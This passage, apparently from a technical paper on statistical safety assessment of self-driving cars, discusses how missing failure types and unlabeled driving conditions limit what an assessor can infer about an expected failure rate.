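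Their rule also assumes that the total number of failures is right and only the types are missing. It does not cover failures that nobody noticed, wrong labels, near misses or differences in severity. A needless touch on the brakes and a missed pedestrian each count as one failure, although they would need very different weights in a claim about deaths.

Missing driving conditions are harder to handle in this way than missing failure types, because the successes lack labels too. Even with no accidents, an assessor who knows only that Popov's cars drove 500 miles would have to consider every way of dividing those miles among the five conditions. If the future mix of conditions is the one the assessor first expected, the least informative division puts all 500 miles in condition 2. The expected X then falls only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, whereas it would fall to 0.0020 if the assessor knew how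 many miles the cars actually drove in each condition.
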